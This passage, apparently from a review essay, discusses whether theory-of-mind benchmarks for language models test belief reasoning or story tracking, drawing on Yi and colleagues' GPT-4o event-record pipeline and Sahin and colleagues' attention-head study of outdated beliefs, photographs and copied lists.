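In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the harder benchmarks mainly test whether a model can follow a complicated story. They had GPT-4o turn each story into a list of simple actions, such as opening a cabinet or telling someone something. An ordinary program then applied fixed rules to the list, ignoring impossible actions and recording the situation after each step. They then gave GPT-4o this record and had it answer the question.

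| Benchmark | GPT-4o alone | With the list of actions | With the checked record | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA, about one person in a house | 61.4% | 77.4% | 88.3% | 82.5% |
| MuMa-ToM, about several people | 41.8% | 79.6% | 88.8% | 93.5% |

The model evidently struggled mainly to follow events, so a low score on these benchmarks is poor evidence that a model can't reason about minds. Toddlers' failure in FB2 may similarly be due to the demands on their memory.

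The improvement doesn't show that tracking events is enough to pass. When Yi and colleagues inspected 40 of the remaining errors, they traced 27 to reasoning about beliefs or hypothetical situations and 13 to a faulty record. Besides physical events, the program records which objects each character has seen and which remarks each has heard, which is close to what Apperly and Butterfill call a registration. The program therefore performs part of the task that a theory-of-mind test is supposed to measure, so not all of the improvement can count as help with tracking physical events.

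The behaviour-rule objection to the infant and ape experiments applies here too, because a model can answer the food truck question by looking up where Alice last saw the truck. Testing a model's actions instead of its answers, as Riemer's team recommends, doesn't remove the problem, because Agent 0 could have helped its teammates by following the rule "tell others what they haven't seen".

Sahin and colleagues provide evidence about what kind of rule a model might be using. They compared the food truck stories with two controls that involve no beliefs. One adapts the children's photograph task, using a photo of the truck taken before it moved. The other uses a few lines of code that either give a list a second name or make a separate copy of it, which keeps the old contents when the original list changes. They then measured how much each of the model's attention heads, components that carry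 information from one part of a text to another, contributed to the answer.

Largely the same attention heads detected that a belief, a photograph or a copied list was out of date. Shifting their activity in the direction associated with outdated photographs changed the model's answers about beliefs as much as shifting it in the direction from the belief stories. People can recognize that a photograph is outdated without recognizing that a belief is, as with the older autistic children who pass only the photograph task.

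This result counts against the idea that the models use a rule specifically about where people search, because photographs and lists don't search. It also counts against the idea that they had only memorised Sally's story. But it suggests that they may pass by using a general ability to detect when a record no longer matches the world, which falls short of understanding minds. Sahin and colleagues acknowledge that the models may also have belief-specific mechanisms, and that their stories are too simple to show whether the same heads matter in more complicated ones.

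Their stories also offer only two possible answers. They recommend adding at least a third, or giving Alice and Bob different beliefs about the same thing. A model would then have to keep track of whose information is out of date, not just notice that someone's is. Sixteen-month-olds apparently failed to keep track of this when a second woman reached for the cup.
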